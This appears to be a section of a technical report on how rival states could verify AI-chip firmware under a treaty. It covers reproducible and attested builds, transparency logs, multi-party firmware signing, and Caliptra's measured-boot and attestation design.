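The causes the researchers found were often mundane. For CCF, a Microsoft framework, the hashes matched once the researchers used the same folder path as Microsoft's build system. The documentation for another project, Gramine, named one version of Linux, but its developers had built the release on another. Ternoa's developers no longer knew everything that had gone into their release. Two other projects created a new security certificate during every build, so the hash changed each time. For 11 of the 17 failures, the researchers never found the cause.

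The choice of build tools made a clear difference. The researchers compared the 84 non-academic projects:

| Main build system | Projects | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that fix every input in advance (Nix, Bazel, Yocto) | 7 | 3 |
| Ready-made Docker image (a packaged software environment) | 9 | 2 |
| Docker image built from a recipe | 11 | 2 |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 |

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. Another said that companies know about the problem but "don't want to invest manpower". One project, though, needed only five to six weeks of one employee's time to make its build reproducible. The developer who prioritized reproducibility found that customers lost interest when they learned what checking a build involves.

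The study covers enclave software, not chip firmware, so its 9% isn't an estimate for AI chips. Most of the projects used one Intel technology, and half of the interviewees were academics. Firmware might be easier to reproduce if it has fewer outside components, but most of the projects in the study published their source code, while NVIDIA has published little about the firmware on its AI chips. The results suggest that reproducibility depends more on incentives than on unsolved technical problems. A treaty could supply the incentive by letting a verifier refuse any hash it couldn't reproduce.

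### Can the experts understand what they read?

A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the code the experts read, but they may have missed a flaw in it, which is more likely when there is more code to read. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines and that people found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system made solely for treaty verification could leave out much of what Linux includes, which might make it possible to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

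Publishing source code also creates a security risk. One developer whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the source code for an urgent fix shows attackers which flaw it repairs before everyone has installed the fix. Under a treaty, both states' experts would need time to review each fix, and the chips would remain vulnerable during the review.

### Builds inside an attested machine

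If a build isn't reproducible, a trusted machine could carry it out once and certify the result. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system that does this inside a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the computer's operator. For treaty firmware, the process would go as follows:

1. A state requests a build of one exact version of the source code and sends a nonce.
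2. The virtual machine starts, and the processor measures its software, including the Kettle program.
3. Kettle fetches the source code and the components it needs, checks them against a list of expected hashes, and compiles the firmware.
4. Kettle writes a record containing the hashes of everything that went into the build and of the firmware that came out.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement from step 2, a hash of the record, and the nonce.

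The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the build machine's measurement is on the verifier's own list, and compares the hashes in the record with those of the source code and the firmware. It doesn't need to repeat the build, so the check still works if the build puts a timestamp in the firmware.

The verifier still needs a reference value for the build machine itself. Kettle's developers therefore made the machine's software reproducible, so that anyone can compile it and compute the expected measurement. Two states could do the same, and they would then need one reproducible build tool instead of a reproducible build for every version of every chip's firmware.

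In exchange, both states have to trust the company that made the build machine's processor. Kettle works on AMD and Intel processors, so the Chinese government would have to rely on an American vendor's signing keys. Repeating the build on a Chinese processor wouldn't confirm the hash, because a build that isn't reproducible would produce a different one.

Physical access to the build machine is another concern. Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from the threats that Kettle resists. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that such processors use to sign reports. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, run the machine. A cloud provider is unlikely to be neutral between rival states, so it would make more sense for both states to guard the machine.

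### Firmware that the vendor won't publish

An attested build can also keep the source code secret. Kettle can receive the code through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the operator never sees it. But a certificate linking secret source code to a binary doesn't show whether the code is safe.

Imamura's proposal adds a program that audits the secret code inside an attested machine. The auditing program might search for known types of flaws, feed the code unusual inputs, ask an AI model to review it, or check a mathematical proof about it. The processor signs the results together with the hash of the source code. The verifier then has three reports to connect:

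- the audit report, which links the test results to a source code hash,
- the build report, which links the same source code hash to a firmware hash, and
- the chip's own report, which should contain that firmware hash.

The vendor could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which tests they require. The prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script, which is far from ready for treaty use. Even a mature version would give the states test results for code that neither had read, so a deliberate flaw that the agreed tests don't cover could go undetected.

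The host state may have secret software that affects the measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the host could then create the reference values together. They would simulate a compliant start-up on technology that keeps the host's code private, and both would record the resulting hashes. Neither side would have to accept the vendor's figures. Baker and colleagues mention this only briefly, as one option, and add that such privacy technology is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the underlying hardware and software.

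### Public logs of firmware hashes

A vendor could publish honest source code and still sign a special firmware image for 500 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of firmware hashes, and the log's operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. If verifiers reject every hash that isn't in the log, the vendor has to log the special image's hash, and both states can see that it matches no published source code. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a design for the Debian version of Linux that was also meant to expose backdoors aimed at particular users.

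These logs usually arrange their hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. With four entries, a, b, c and d, the operator computes

root = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

and signs the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator sends d and H(a || b). The verifier computes H(c || d), combines it with H(a || b), and checks that the result equals the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows. With 1,000 entries it needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256.

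A consistency proof shows that a log's newer root still includes everything under an older one. Google (2023), which runs such a log for its Pixel phones' firmware, advises users to check the consistency proof before looking for their firmware version. *SoK* (2023), a survey of these logs, explains that the proofs are short because the tree grows in only one direction.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols*, a 2023 paper on proving such systems secure, says that nobody has to trust the log's operator because anyone can verify the data. This holds only if everyone sees the same log. A dishonest operator could show the inspectors' computers a version with the special image and show the public a version without it. A talk published by the IACR, an association of cryptographers, calls this a split-view attack and recommends having independent parties, called witnesses, also sign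 each root. *Named policies for Sigsum*, Glasklar Teknik's article about one such logging system, explains that each verifier sets a rule for how many witness signatures it requires.

Under a treaty, each state could run a witness, and verifiers could require both signatures. An operator could then show the two states conflicting logs only if both witnesses signed both versions, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

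A log records firmware images but doesn't check them against the source code, so someone has to watch for new entries, rebuild the firmware from source and object if the hashes differ. The states could agree not to accept a new hash until it had been in the log for 30 days, though that would delay urgent fixes too. A log also can't reveal that a report is forged, because the forger can use a hash that is already logged.

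### Chips that demand proof of logging

If only the verifier checks the log, an unlogged image can run until the chip's next report. The chip could instead refuse to start firmware without proof that its hash is in the log. Strömberg (2019) proposed this for servers in *System Transparency*. Each server's boot firmware would contain the owner's key and a log's key, preferably for a log run by an independent organisation. The server would start only software that the owner had approved and the log had recorded. Strömberg argued that this might deter outsiders from using legal pressure to make a company secretly alter its systems, because the altered version would have to appear in public. The same deterrent would be useful against a government that controls a chip vendor.

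The tools are still immature. The System Transparency project has a boot program that can be customised to require logging before the main operating system starts. A newer software library, *boot-transparency* (2026), is meant to check proofs offline and support rules requiring several signatures. In January its documentation warned that the code was incomplete and didn't work.

ArmoredWitness, a small device for running a witness, combines several of these ideas. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, it has open-source hardware and software, reproducible builds and a firmware log, and it verifies its start-up code from the ROM upwards. Transparency.dev's *armored-witness-boot* specifies that the log must also include the boot loader. The device is much simpler than an AI chip, but a guarantee processor could follow the same pattern.

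Building the log's key into the chip would let the log's operator block an update by refusing to record it. The states would have to divide this power in the same way as the power to sign firmware.

### Compromised compilers

Reproducible builds don't help if both states use the same compromised compiler. The compiler could insert a hidden switch into the firmware whenever it recognised that it was compiling the operation counter. Both states would then get the same binary and hash, even though the switch wasn't in the source code. A compiler can also insert its malicious code into new versions of itself, so reading the compiler's source code isn't enough to rule this out.

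The states could reduce this risk by starting from different compilers. Each would use its own trusted compiler to build the agreed compiler from source code, then use the agreed compiler to build the firmware. If only one of the starting compilers was compromised, the firmware hashes would probably differ. Attested builds have the same weakness. Imamura acknowledges that a malicious compiler inside the build machine defeats the scheme, so outsiders must be able to inspect the machine's software.

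### Devices that check each other

Hash lists are harder to use when devices have to check each other directly. Suppose an American and a Chinese guarantee processor each refuse to share data until the other proves that it runs accepted firmware. Writing each device's expected hash into the other's firmware would start an endless cycle of updates. Adding the Chinese hash to the American firmware changes the American hash, and updating that hash in the Chinese firmware then changes the Chinese hash.

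If all the devices can run the same firmware, each can use its own measurement as the reference value for the others. That would suit a data centre of identical guarantee processors. For devices with different firmware, a trusted third party could supply the hashes, but rival states may not have a third party they both trust.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) shows how to avoid the third party. The theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, implies that a program can reconstruct its own source code, and an extended version covers groups of programs. In Imamura's method, both programs contain the same block of data, from which either can reconstruct the full source code of both. The American device would reconstruct the Chinese firmware's source code, compile it with a reproducible build and compute the expected hash. This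 avoids the endless updating because neither program has to contain the other's hash.

In a small test on Amazon's cloud, each program took about seven seconds to rebuild the other and compute its reference value. Larger programs would take longer, and each device would have to carry the tools for compiling the other's firmware, which would make it harder to keep a guarantee processor small. A bug fix in the American firmware would change the shared data and therefore the Chinese device's hash, so both states would have to install new firmware and revise their lists.

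## Can the power to sign firmware be divided among rival states?

Even if both states have read the firmware's source code and reproduced its hash, a chip with secure boot won't run it until the vendor signs it. The best way to fix this within secure boot is to require several signers, so that no single company or government can approve firmware alone. Caliptra already does this on a small scale by checking a vendor's and an owner's signature on the same firmware. A treaty would need a rule for more signers, including rivals.

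### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give an algorithm for a guarantee processor that accepts an update if at least k of n authorized parties have signed it. The processor has a list of the n signers and their public keys. The update arrives with a set of signatures, each labelled with a signer's name, and the processor checks it as follows:

1. It hashes the firmware image.
2. It takes a signature and ignores it if the signer isn't on the list.
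3. It also ignores the signature if it has already counted a valid one from that signer.
4. Otherwise, it uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash, and adds one to the count if the signature is valid.
5. It accepts the image as soon as the count reaches k. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the image.

Step 3 stops one signer from sending the same signature k times, but the processor can't tell whether two names on the list belong to the same government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that a state with several votes would want its representatives to vote as a bloc. If one state controls k of the names, it can sign firmware alone, as the vendor could.

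The chip has to protect the list and k as carefully as a root key, because a host that could set k to 1 would need only one friendly signer. A designer could hash the list and k together and burn that hash into fuses, which would take no more room than the hash of a single key. The chip would also need rollback protection, because the algorithm doesn't check version numbers.

### How many signers can approve or block

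If an image needs signatures from k of n signers, any k who collude can approve whatever image they like. Blocking an image takes at least n − k + 1 refusals, which leave only k − 1 signers. (Aarne and Petrie put a blocking share at n − k, which is one too few.) The two group sizes add up to n + 1, so raising the approval threshold by one lowers the number needed to block by one.

Suppose there are five signers: the United States and an ally, China and an ally, and one neutral country.

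| Signatures required (k) | Signers needed to block | Can one bloc and the neutral approve without the other bloc? | Can one bloc block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Yes, and a bloc doesn't need the neutral | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | No | Yes, and so can any single signer |

With k = 3, a bloc that persuades the neutral country to sign can load new firmware onto every chip, including the other bloc's. With k = 4, both blocs must take part, so either can block new firmware. The neutral country is then mainly a backup that can sign if one of the other signers is unavailable. This makes k = 4 more suitable for rival states, especially as they would struggle to agree on a neutral country.

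At k = 4, each bloc's veto still requires both of its members to withhold their signatures. If the United States pressured China's ally into signing, or stole the ally's key, it would need only its own ally and the neutral signer to reach the four signatures that approve an image. China would probably want a rule that names it as a required signer. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021), which describes a signing system for network data, shows that one rule can combine required signers with any k of the others. The treaty's rule could require the American signature, the Chinese signature and any one of the other three.

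If either state had only one signing key and lost it, all updates would stop. To avoid this, each state could keep three keys in different places, and the chip could require signatures from two of each state's three keys. A state could then lose one key and still sign updates, while a thief would need to steal two keys from the same state to forge its approval.

Dividing the keys also protects against outsiders. Suppose each of the five keys has a 5% chance of being stolen over the life of the treaty, and the thefts are independent. If a single key were enough to sign firmware, a thief would have a 5% chance of getting it. The chance of getting at least three of the five keys is only about 0.12%, and the chance of getting at least four is about 0.003%. The risk would be much higher if all the signers used the same model of signing device and it had a flaw.

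Requiring more signatures increases the risk that lost keys will block firmware updates. If each of five keys has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the chance of having too few left to sign anything is 0.12% when three signatures are required, 2.3% when four are required and 23% when all five are required. The remaining signers couldn't even approve an update that replaced the lost keys.

### Protecting the outvoted state

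Aarne and Petrie suggest that if states had no veto, a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state, or threaten restrictions to make a leading AI developer share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, and their basic design requires every member of a small group of approvers to sign. Smaller states could join together as one approver. The drawback is that a new restriction can pass only if the approver least worried about AI's risks agrees.

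Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need a smaller majority. They also allow an update to change who can sign later ones, which is useful when a state joins the treaty but dangerous if the threshold is low. With k = 3, the American bloc and the neutral could remove both Chinese keys in a single update.

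Changes to the list of signers should therefore need the highest threshold. The code that enforces this threshold has to be stored where ordinary updates can't change it, or the signers of an ordinary update could replace it.

### Separate signatures or one shared signature

In Petrie and Aarne's algorithm, each signer has its own complete key, and the chip checks each signature separately. With a threshold signature, the signers instead hold shares of one private key. Any k of them can together produce a single signature without putting the whole key in one place.

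As a toy example, suppose there are three signers, k = 2, and the private key is 5, hidden in the line y = 5 + 3x. The signers receive the values of y at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key. The first two signers, for instance, can compute the key as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

They can sign without revealing their shares. A Schnorr signature, a common type, includes the number

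r + c × key

where r is a secret random number and c comes from a hash that covers the message. Suppose c is 4. The first signer chooses the random number 6 and sends 6 + 4 × (2 × 8) = 70. The second chooses 7 and sends 7 − 4 × 11 = −37. The total is 33, which is what someone with the whole key would get using r = 13, since 13 + 4 × 5 = 33. (Real schemes use enormous numbers and remainders, so that nobody can work backwards to the shares.)

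*RFC 9591* specifies a protocol of this kind called FROST, which adds protection against forgery and takes two rounds of messages. It can produce signatures accepted by unmodified software for EdDSA, a widely used signature standard.

| | Separate signatures | One threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Visible afterwards | Who signed | Often only that enough parties signed |
| What the boot ROM must do | Check several signatures and count them | Check one ordinary signature |
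| Replacing a signer | The chip must accept a new key and reject the old one | The signers create new shares, and the chip's public key stays the same |
| Resisting quantum computers | Each signer can use an existing standard | The signers need a special protocol for that standard |

The first row matters most if inspectors find an image that nobody admits to approving. With separate signatures, the image identifies the keys that signed it. Boneh and Komlo, in a paper published by the IACR, distinguish private threshold signatures, which hide the participants, from accountable ones, which reveal them and prevent one group from framing another. With a private signature, every state could deny taking part, and an innocent state couldn't prove that it hadn't.

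Separate signatures also make it easier to remove a signer. Porechna (2026), in *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization*, points out that signers can replace their keys one at a time and use different signature methods. Once a chip has dropped a former signer's key, that key is useless on that chip. Creating new shares of a threshold key doesn't cancel the old ones, because the chip's public key stays the same. If k former holders kept their old shares, they could still combine them to sign.

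Petrie and Aarne would like the signatures to resist quantum computers, which is harder with threshold signatures. The main new standard, ML-DSA, makes the signer discard any attempt that could leak information about the key. *TALUS* (2026) explains that this check involves secret values, so signers who hold only shares of the key usually need several rounds of communication to carry it out. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that one earlier solution adds so much random noise that the signature grows to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the standard size. An ordinary ML-DSA checker would reject such a signature. *TALUS* does most of the checking before the message to be signed arrives and then needs only one or two rounds.

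Signing speed hardly matters when five governments sign firmware only a few times a year. A bigger concern is that these protocols are new, and a mistake in one could expose the key for every chip. For SLH-DSA, another quantum-resistant standard, Porechna found no complete purpose-built scheme that works without a trusted dealer to hand out the key shares.

Separate signatures and threshold signing both already protect large sums of money. Porechna cites Safe, whose accounts count separate signatures, and the custody companies Fireblocks and BitGo, which use threshold signing. For a treaty, separate signatures seem better on new chips because they show who signed and use ordinary cryptography. Threshold signatures are mainly useful for chips whose boot ROM can check only one signature.

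The states could instead put a complete key in a hardware security module, a protected device that signs only after enough parties approve. This also works with an ordinary boot ROM. But as Porechna notes, anyone who breaks into the module can sign without the approvals. The treaty parties would also have to agree on where to keep the module.

### Removing the vendor's key

None of this helps if the vendor can still sign alone. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's key as the way to hand approval to a chosen verifier. On a chip with a spare key slot, the transfer could go as follows:

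1. The treaty parties jointly generate a new threshold key, so that nobody ever has the whole private key.
2. The vendor signs an image that writes a hash of the new public key into the chip's spare slot.
3. The treaty parties sign a test image, and the chip shows that it accepts it.
4. The chip burns the fuse that revokes the vendor's key.
5. The chip sends an attestation that lists the keys it now trusts.

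Revoking the vendor's key before the new one works could leave the chip unable to accept firmware from anyone. The vendor has to cooperate in step 2, and the host has to load the images on every chip. The host might leave 500 of its 20,000 chips under the vendor's control, so the verifier needs a report from each chip.

It would be quicker for the vendor to split its existing private key into shares for the states. The chips wouldn't need any changes because their fuses already match that key. But the vendor could secretly keep a copy of the whole key.

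Transferring signing power from the vendor to the treaty parties fails if the vendor's key is in the boot ROM and the chip has no way to disable it. The treaty parties might need four signatures to approve firmware, but the vendor could still approve it alone, and adding more treaty signers wouldn't change that.

OpenTitan's division between silicon creator and silicon owner illustrates the problem. Suppose the treaty body becomes the owner and the vendor remains the creator, with the vendor's keys in the ROM. The vendor signs the boot stage that checks the treaty body's signatures and handles transfers of ownership. It could sign a new version of that stage that accepts firmware from someone else, and chips already in use would still accept the vendor's signature.

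In new chips, the treaty parties could take the creator's role and put their own keys in the ROM from the start. They would have to agree before production begins, or the chip would have to be designed so that the signing keys could be added later under joint supervision. For AI chips with several internal processors, such as the H100, the parties would have to replace the vendor's key on every processor whose firmware could interfere with the operation counter.

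### Secret signatures

A state can show the signature to prove that it signed an update, but proving that it signed no others is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key. Even then, the other states would have to be sure that they knew about every such device.

With k = 3, the American bloc and the neutral signer could publicly sign version 9 and secretly sign a second image that undercounts operations on American chips. China would see only the public version. With k = 4, the secret image would also need a signature from the Chinese bloc. The strongest reason to divide signing authority is that a secret image would then require cooperation between rivals instead of a decision by one company.

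Aarne and Petrie describe a related risk when firmware expires. Suppose the approvers agree on a stricter version 9, but any one of them can extend the life of version 8. A state could sign the agreement but secretly extend version 8 for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that version 9 existed. If extensions needed several signatures, the state would have to find accomplices. Attestation would also reveal the old version, unless the state claimed that the chips had been lost.

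As another remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a guarantee processor that adds a serial number to everything it signs. If the other states have seen signatures 41 and 43, they can ask what number 42 was for. This works only if the key has never existed outside the processor, and it can't reveal a secret signature until the other states see a later one. A public log of signed images would make secret signing harder still if chips refused any image not in the log. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the signing device to future research.

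### Deadlock as the price

Signers who can block a bad update can also block a good one. Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 8 that lets a host switch off the operation counter. With k = 4, the Chinese bloc could refuse to sign the repair until the United States made concessions on chip exports, leaving the flaw in every chip until then.

A deadline would pressure both sides to agree, but it could also make a deadlock more damaging. If version 8 expires after 90 days and the parties can't agree on version 9, all the chips stop. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign any update. Its rivals' chips would shut down while its own kept working.

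Letting some of the approvers extend the old version reduces this danger, but the parties then have to decide how many approvals an extension needs. If one is enough, any state can keep outdated firmware in use. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can withhold it to extract concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting expired chips fall back to a limited set of permitted uses, though they expect this to be very difficult in early versions. Some governments might welcome the veto because they believe AI development should continue only with the consent of all the major powers.

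Nobody has tested how rival governments would manage such a system. Ansari rates a similar idea, in which several parties must approve a training run before it starts, as speculative and finds no prototype. The unanswered questions include how to choose the signers, how to manage their keys and what to do when one doesn't respond.

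## How does Caliptra combine signature checks with measurement?

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their data-centre chips. It checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures on its own firmware, stores measurements of the chip's other firmware, and signs reports on what it has recorded. Its circuit design and code are public, so Chinese and American experts could both study them, which they can't do with the root of trust in an NVIDIA H100.

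Caliptra is also fairly small. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, Bryankel (2025) counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete design, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. CHIPS Alliance, which publishes the specification, expects Caliptra to take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

### Who maintains it and which chips contain it

Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022. Anyone can contribute code or build Caliptra into a chip, but these four companies form its technical committee. According to a CHIPS Alliance presentation, the committee decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and controls licensing of the trademark. All four companies are American, so China would have no vote on a change to the boot ROM. A Chinese company could maintain its own version because the licence is open, but chips that altered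 the core design could not carry the trademark, and foreign experts would have to review the Chinese version separately.

The dates below come from the presentation's roadmap and, for version 2.1, from the release announcement by CHIPS Alliance (2025).

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Device identity, measurement, attestation, owner's signature |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Bug fixes, faster signature checks |
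| 2.0 | April 2025 | Subsystem mode, quantum-resistant ML-DSA signatures |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange, key management for encrypted storage |

By August 2026, engineers were working on Caliptra 2.2, which can receive its firmware over USB, according to the CHIPS Alliance conference programme (2026).

It is harder to establish which chips on the market contain Caliptra. In an early report, *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to demand it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" in October 2025 but named no chips. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, says it has integrated Caliptra and demonstrated it with two generations of AMD server processors. TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay* lists Caliptra 2.0 among the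 security technologies in Microsoft's Azure cloud, again without identifying a chip. Kelly (2025) makes clear in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* that the security chip Microsoft put in all its new Azure servers in 2025 is a separate product for storing keys.

None of these sources identifies an AI chip that contains Caliptra. NVIDIA helped found the project, but the H100 went on sale before version 1.0 existed. A treaty that required Caliptra would therefore probably have to wait for new chips.

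### Passive mode

Version 1 has only passive mode, and version 2 still offers it. In this mode, Caliptra keeps the records while the surrounding chip manages its own start-up:

1. The power comes on, and Caliptra's boot ROM and the surrounding chip's boot ROM both start.
2. The surrounding chip's ROM hashes the first firmware it is about to run, sends the hash to Caliptra, and runs the firmware.
3. Each piece of firmware does the same for the next one.
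4. At some point, the surrounding chip passes Caliptra its own firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
5. The later stages keep sending measurements, and Caliptra's firmware can now sign reports.

Until Caliptra's own firmware is running, its ROM can store at most eight measurements. A chip that loads nine pieces of code or sensitive settings before then must switch off attestation until the next full restart. This is inconvenient, but otherwise a report that left out the ninth measurement could look complete.

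In passive mode, Caliptra doesn't block the chip's other firmware. If engineers at the data centre load the altered management firmware, the chip runs it unless the vendor has added a separate signature check. The measurement should then be 46 instead of 45.

But Caliptra receives only the firmware's hash. If the surrounding chip loads the altered version and sends 45, Caliptra stores 45 and later signs it. CHIPS Alliance lists this attack in its table of threats but leaves the countermeasure blank. The security company NCC Group reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft. Its report, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), concludes that the real root of trust for measurement in this mode is the component that loads Caliptra's firmware. On most chips that component is likely to be proprietary, so rival states could read all of Caliptra's code and still have to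 trust code they can't see.

### Subsystem mode

In subsystem mode, Caliptra also decides which other firmware may run. It works with a small second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the vendor's code for that particular chip. The start-up goes as follows:

1. A controller on the circuit board sends Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
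2. The controller sends a manifest, a signed list of hashes for the chip's other firmware. Caliptra checks the signature and measures the manifest.
3. The controller sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra puts it in memory that the MCU can't yet reach, hashes it and looks for the hash in the manifest. If the hash is there, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU runs the firmware.
4. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware. Caliptra hashes each piece and sets its go bit only if the manifest allows it.

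If the manifest lists a hash of 45 for the management firmware, Caliptra won't release a version that hashes to 46. The vendor could sign a new manifest that lists 46, and the altered firmware would run. But the manifest's measurement would change too, so a verifier could tell that something had changed.

The protection depends on how the vendor connects Caliptra to the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance requires that firmware not run until Caliptra approves it, but only recommends ways to enforce this for processors outside the subsystem. On an AI chip with several internal processors, the vendor would have to prevent each one from running its firmware until its go bit is set.

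The MCU also needs scrutiny because, in step 4, it can copy firmware to its destination while sending the same firmware to Caliptra for hashing. Malicious MCU firmware could try to send accepted code to Caliptra and altered code to the processor, so both states would want to read the MCU's firmware and reproduce its hash. The MCU's ROM also starts before Caliptra's firmware and has to report any sensitive settings it loads, so the states would still rely partly on the ROM to report them accurately.

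### The vendor's signature and the owner's signature

Once a chip has left its unprogrammed state, Caliptra's firmware needs a valid vendor signature. The chip's fuses contain a 384-bit hash of the vendor's key list. According to the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification, that list can hold four elliptic-curve (ECC) keys, and four fuse bits record which of them the vendor has revoked.

The owner, normally the company that buys the chip, signs the same firmware, but Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware file itself. If the chip has no stored hash to compare it with, anyone could put a new key in the file and sign with it, so the signature would show only that somebody had the matching private key. If the surrounding chip supplies a hash of the owner's keys from its fuses, Caliptra rejects firmware with any other owner key, so the firmware needs the owner's signature to start.

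Before Caliptra runs its first changeable code, its ROM measures several facts, including the vendor's key hash, the owner's key hash, whether the owner's hash came from fuses, whether debugging was locked, and whether rollback protection was disabled. On paper, this satisfies Matthew Garrett's three conditions for proving that secure boot was on: the ROM measures the policy first, includes the trusted keys in the measurement, and checks the signatures. But it satisfies them only for Caliptra's own firmware. In passive mode, the rest of the chip could still have its signature checks switched off.

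### From the factory key to the signed report

Caliptra uses DICE, which builds measurements into a chip's keys. The chain of keys starts with the device secret from the factory, and each key signs a certificate for the next.

| Key | What it depends on | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the factory identity | The device secret | The vendor |
| LDevID, the owner's version of the identity | The device secret and random values that the owner adds | IDevID |
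| First-code key | LDevID's secret, the first changeable code, and the security settings and signing keys | LDevID |
| Runtime key | The first-code key's secret and the main Caliptra firmware | First-code key |
| Report key | The runtime key's secret and measurements of the chip's other firmware | Runtime key |

Caliptra signs the verifier's nonce with its report key. The verifier then works down the chain, deciding whether it trusts the identity, comparing the measurements of the first code and the main firmware with its reference values, and only then reading the later measurements, which the main firmware reported. The order matters because malicious Caliptra firmware could misreport those later measurements. It could not misreport its own measurement, because the code that ran before it had already put that measurement in a certificate.

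Debug access is a common way to get around checks like these. If someone unlocks debugging on a finished chip, Caliptra erases its secrets and switches to a publicly known debug value, so the chip can no longer sign with its real identity.

Caliptra can also update its main firmware without a restart, so a host could run a flawed version for a day and then replace it. To expose this, Caliptra keeps one register for the current version and another for every version since the last full restart. Suppose versions A, B and C have the hashes 30, 31 and 32, and B has a flaw. Under the toy rule, new = (10 × old + m) mod 97, the history register ends at 41 if the host goes straight from A to C, and at 44 if it runs B in between. The current register holds 32 in both cases. However, a full restart clears the history, so a host could run B between two reports and then cut the power.

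### What the owner's random values protect against

A thief who copied the device secret before delivery can't calculate the LDevID key, because the key also depends on values that the owner adds. This is true as long as the thief can't interfere with enrolment or extract those values later.

CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chip mix each supplied value with its own random number before burning the result into fuses. A state that supplied a value could not then calculate the stored value. But the surrounding chip does the mixing, so the vendor writes that code.

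CHIPS Alliance also warns that the added values don't help if someone later obtains the fuse data, for instance when a chip goes back for repair. Caliptra has only two slots for these values. If each state filled one when the chips arrived, a chip returning from the vendor would have no room for a fresh value, and the states would probably have to replace the chip.

Until recently, owners needed a different method for each vendor to certify the LDevID key. The August conference programme describes a common specification that lets data-centre operators and their customers install their own identity certificates, independent of the vendor's. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to adopt it. The treaty parties could use it to issue certificates themselves, but each request would carry proof from the chip's existing identity, so parties that distrusted the vendor would still need to witness the enrolment.

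### Who should be the owner under a treaty?

Who can get a new Caliptra image signed depends on which government can direct the vendor, because every image needs both the vendor's signature and the owner's. Suppose the 20,000 chips are in China, the United States is the verifier, and the fuses contain the owner's key hash. The table shows who could obtain both signatures in this case.

| Owner | Chips from an American vendor | Chips from a Chinese vendor |
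|---|---|---|
| Host state (China) | Both states have to cooperate | China can obtain both signatures alone |
| Verifier (United States) | The United States can obtain both signatures alone | Both states have to cooperate |
| Joint body that needs both states' approval | Both states have to cooperate | Both states have to cooperate |

If China were the owner, an American vendor could not get a secret image accepted without China's signature. The vendor would also have to sign each image, so it could withhold a security fix that China wanted. If the vendor were Chinese too, China's signature as owner would give the United States no extra assurance, and American inspectors would have to rely on the measurements.

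Making the United States the owner would work better for the Chinese vendor's chips. China could no longer load altered Caliptra firmware with only its own company's signature. But the United States could refuse to sign a firmware fix, and the Chinese vendor could still certify false identity keys without the owner's signature. With an American vendor, the United States could approve any firmware image it liked, although staff in the Chinese data centre would still have to load it.

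A joint body is the best choice of owner for a treaty that covers both countries' chips, because the owner doesn't then have to be matched to the vendor's nationality. But the joint body can't force the vendor to sign. If it approved version 9 and the vendor refused to sign it, the chips would stay on version 8. The vendor would also still design the ROM, program the factory secrets and certify the identities.

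Caliptra's ROM has no rule for requiring signatures from several owners. The owner can list more than one key, but the list is meant for changing keys. A joint body would therefore have to sign as a single owner, using either a threshold protocol or a jointly guarded signing device. Version 2 images carry two types of signature from each signer, so a threshold protocol would have to work for both.

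The parties could also reverse the roles on new chips. If the factory burned the hash of the joint body's key into the vendor's fuses, the company could become the owner. The states would then control the signature that every chip requires, and a chip would check the company's signature only if someone had also stored the hash of the company's key. This arrangement would still depend on the factory burning the correct value.

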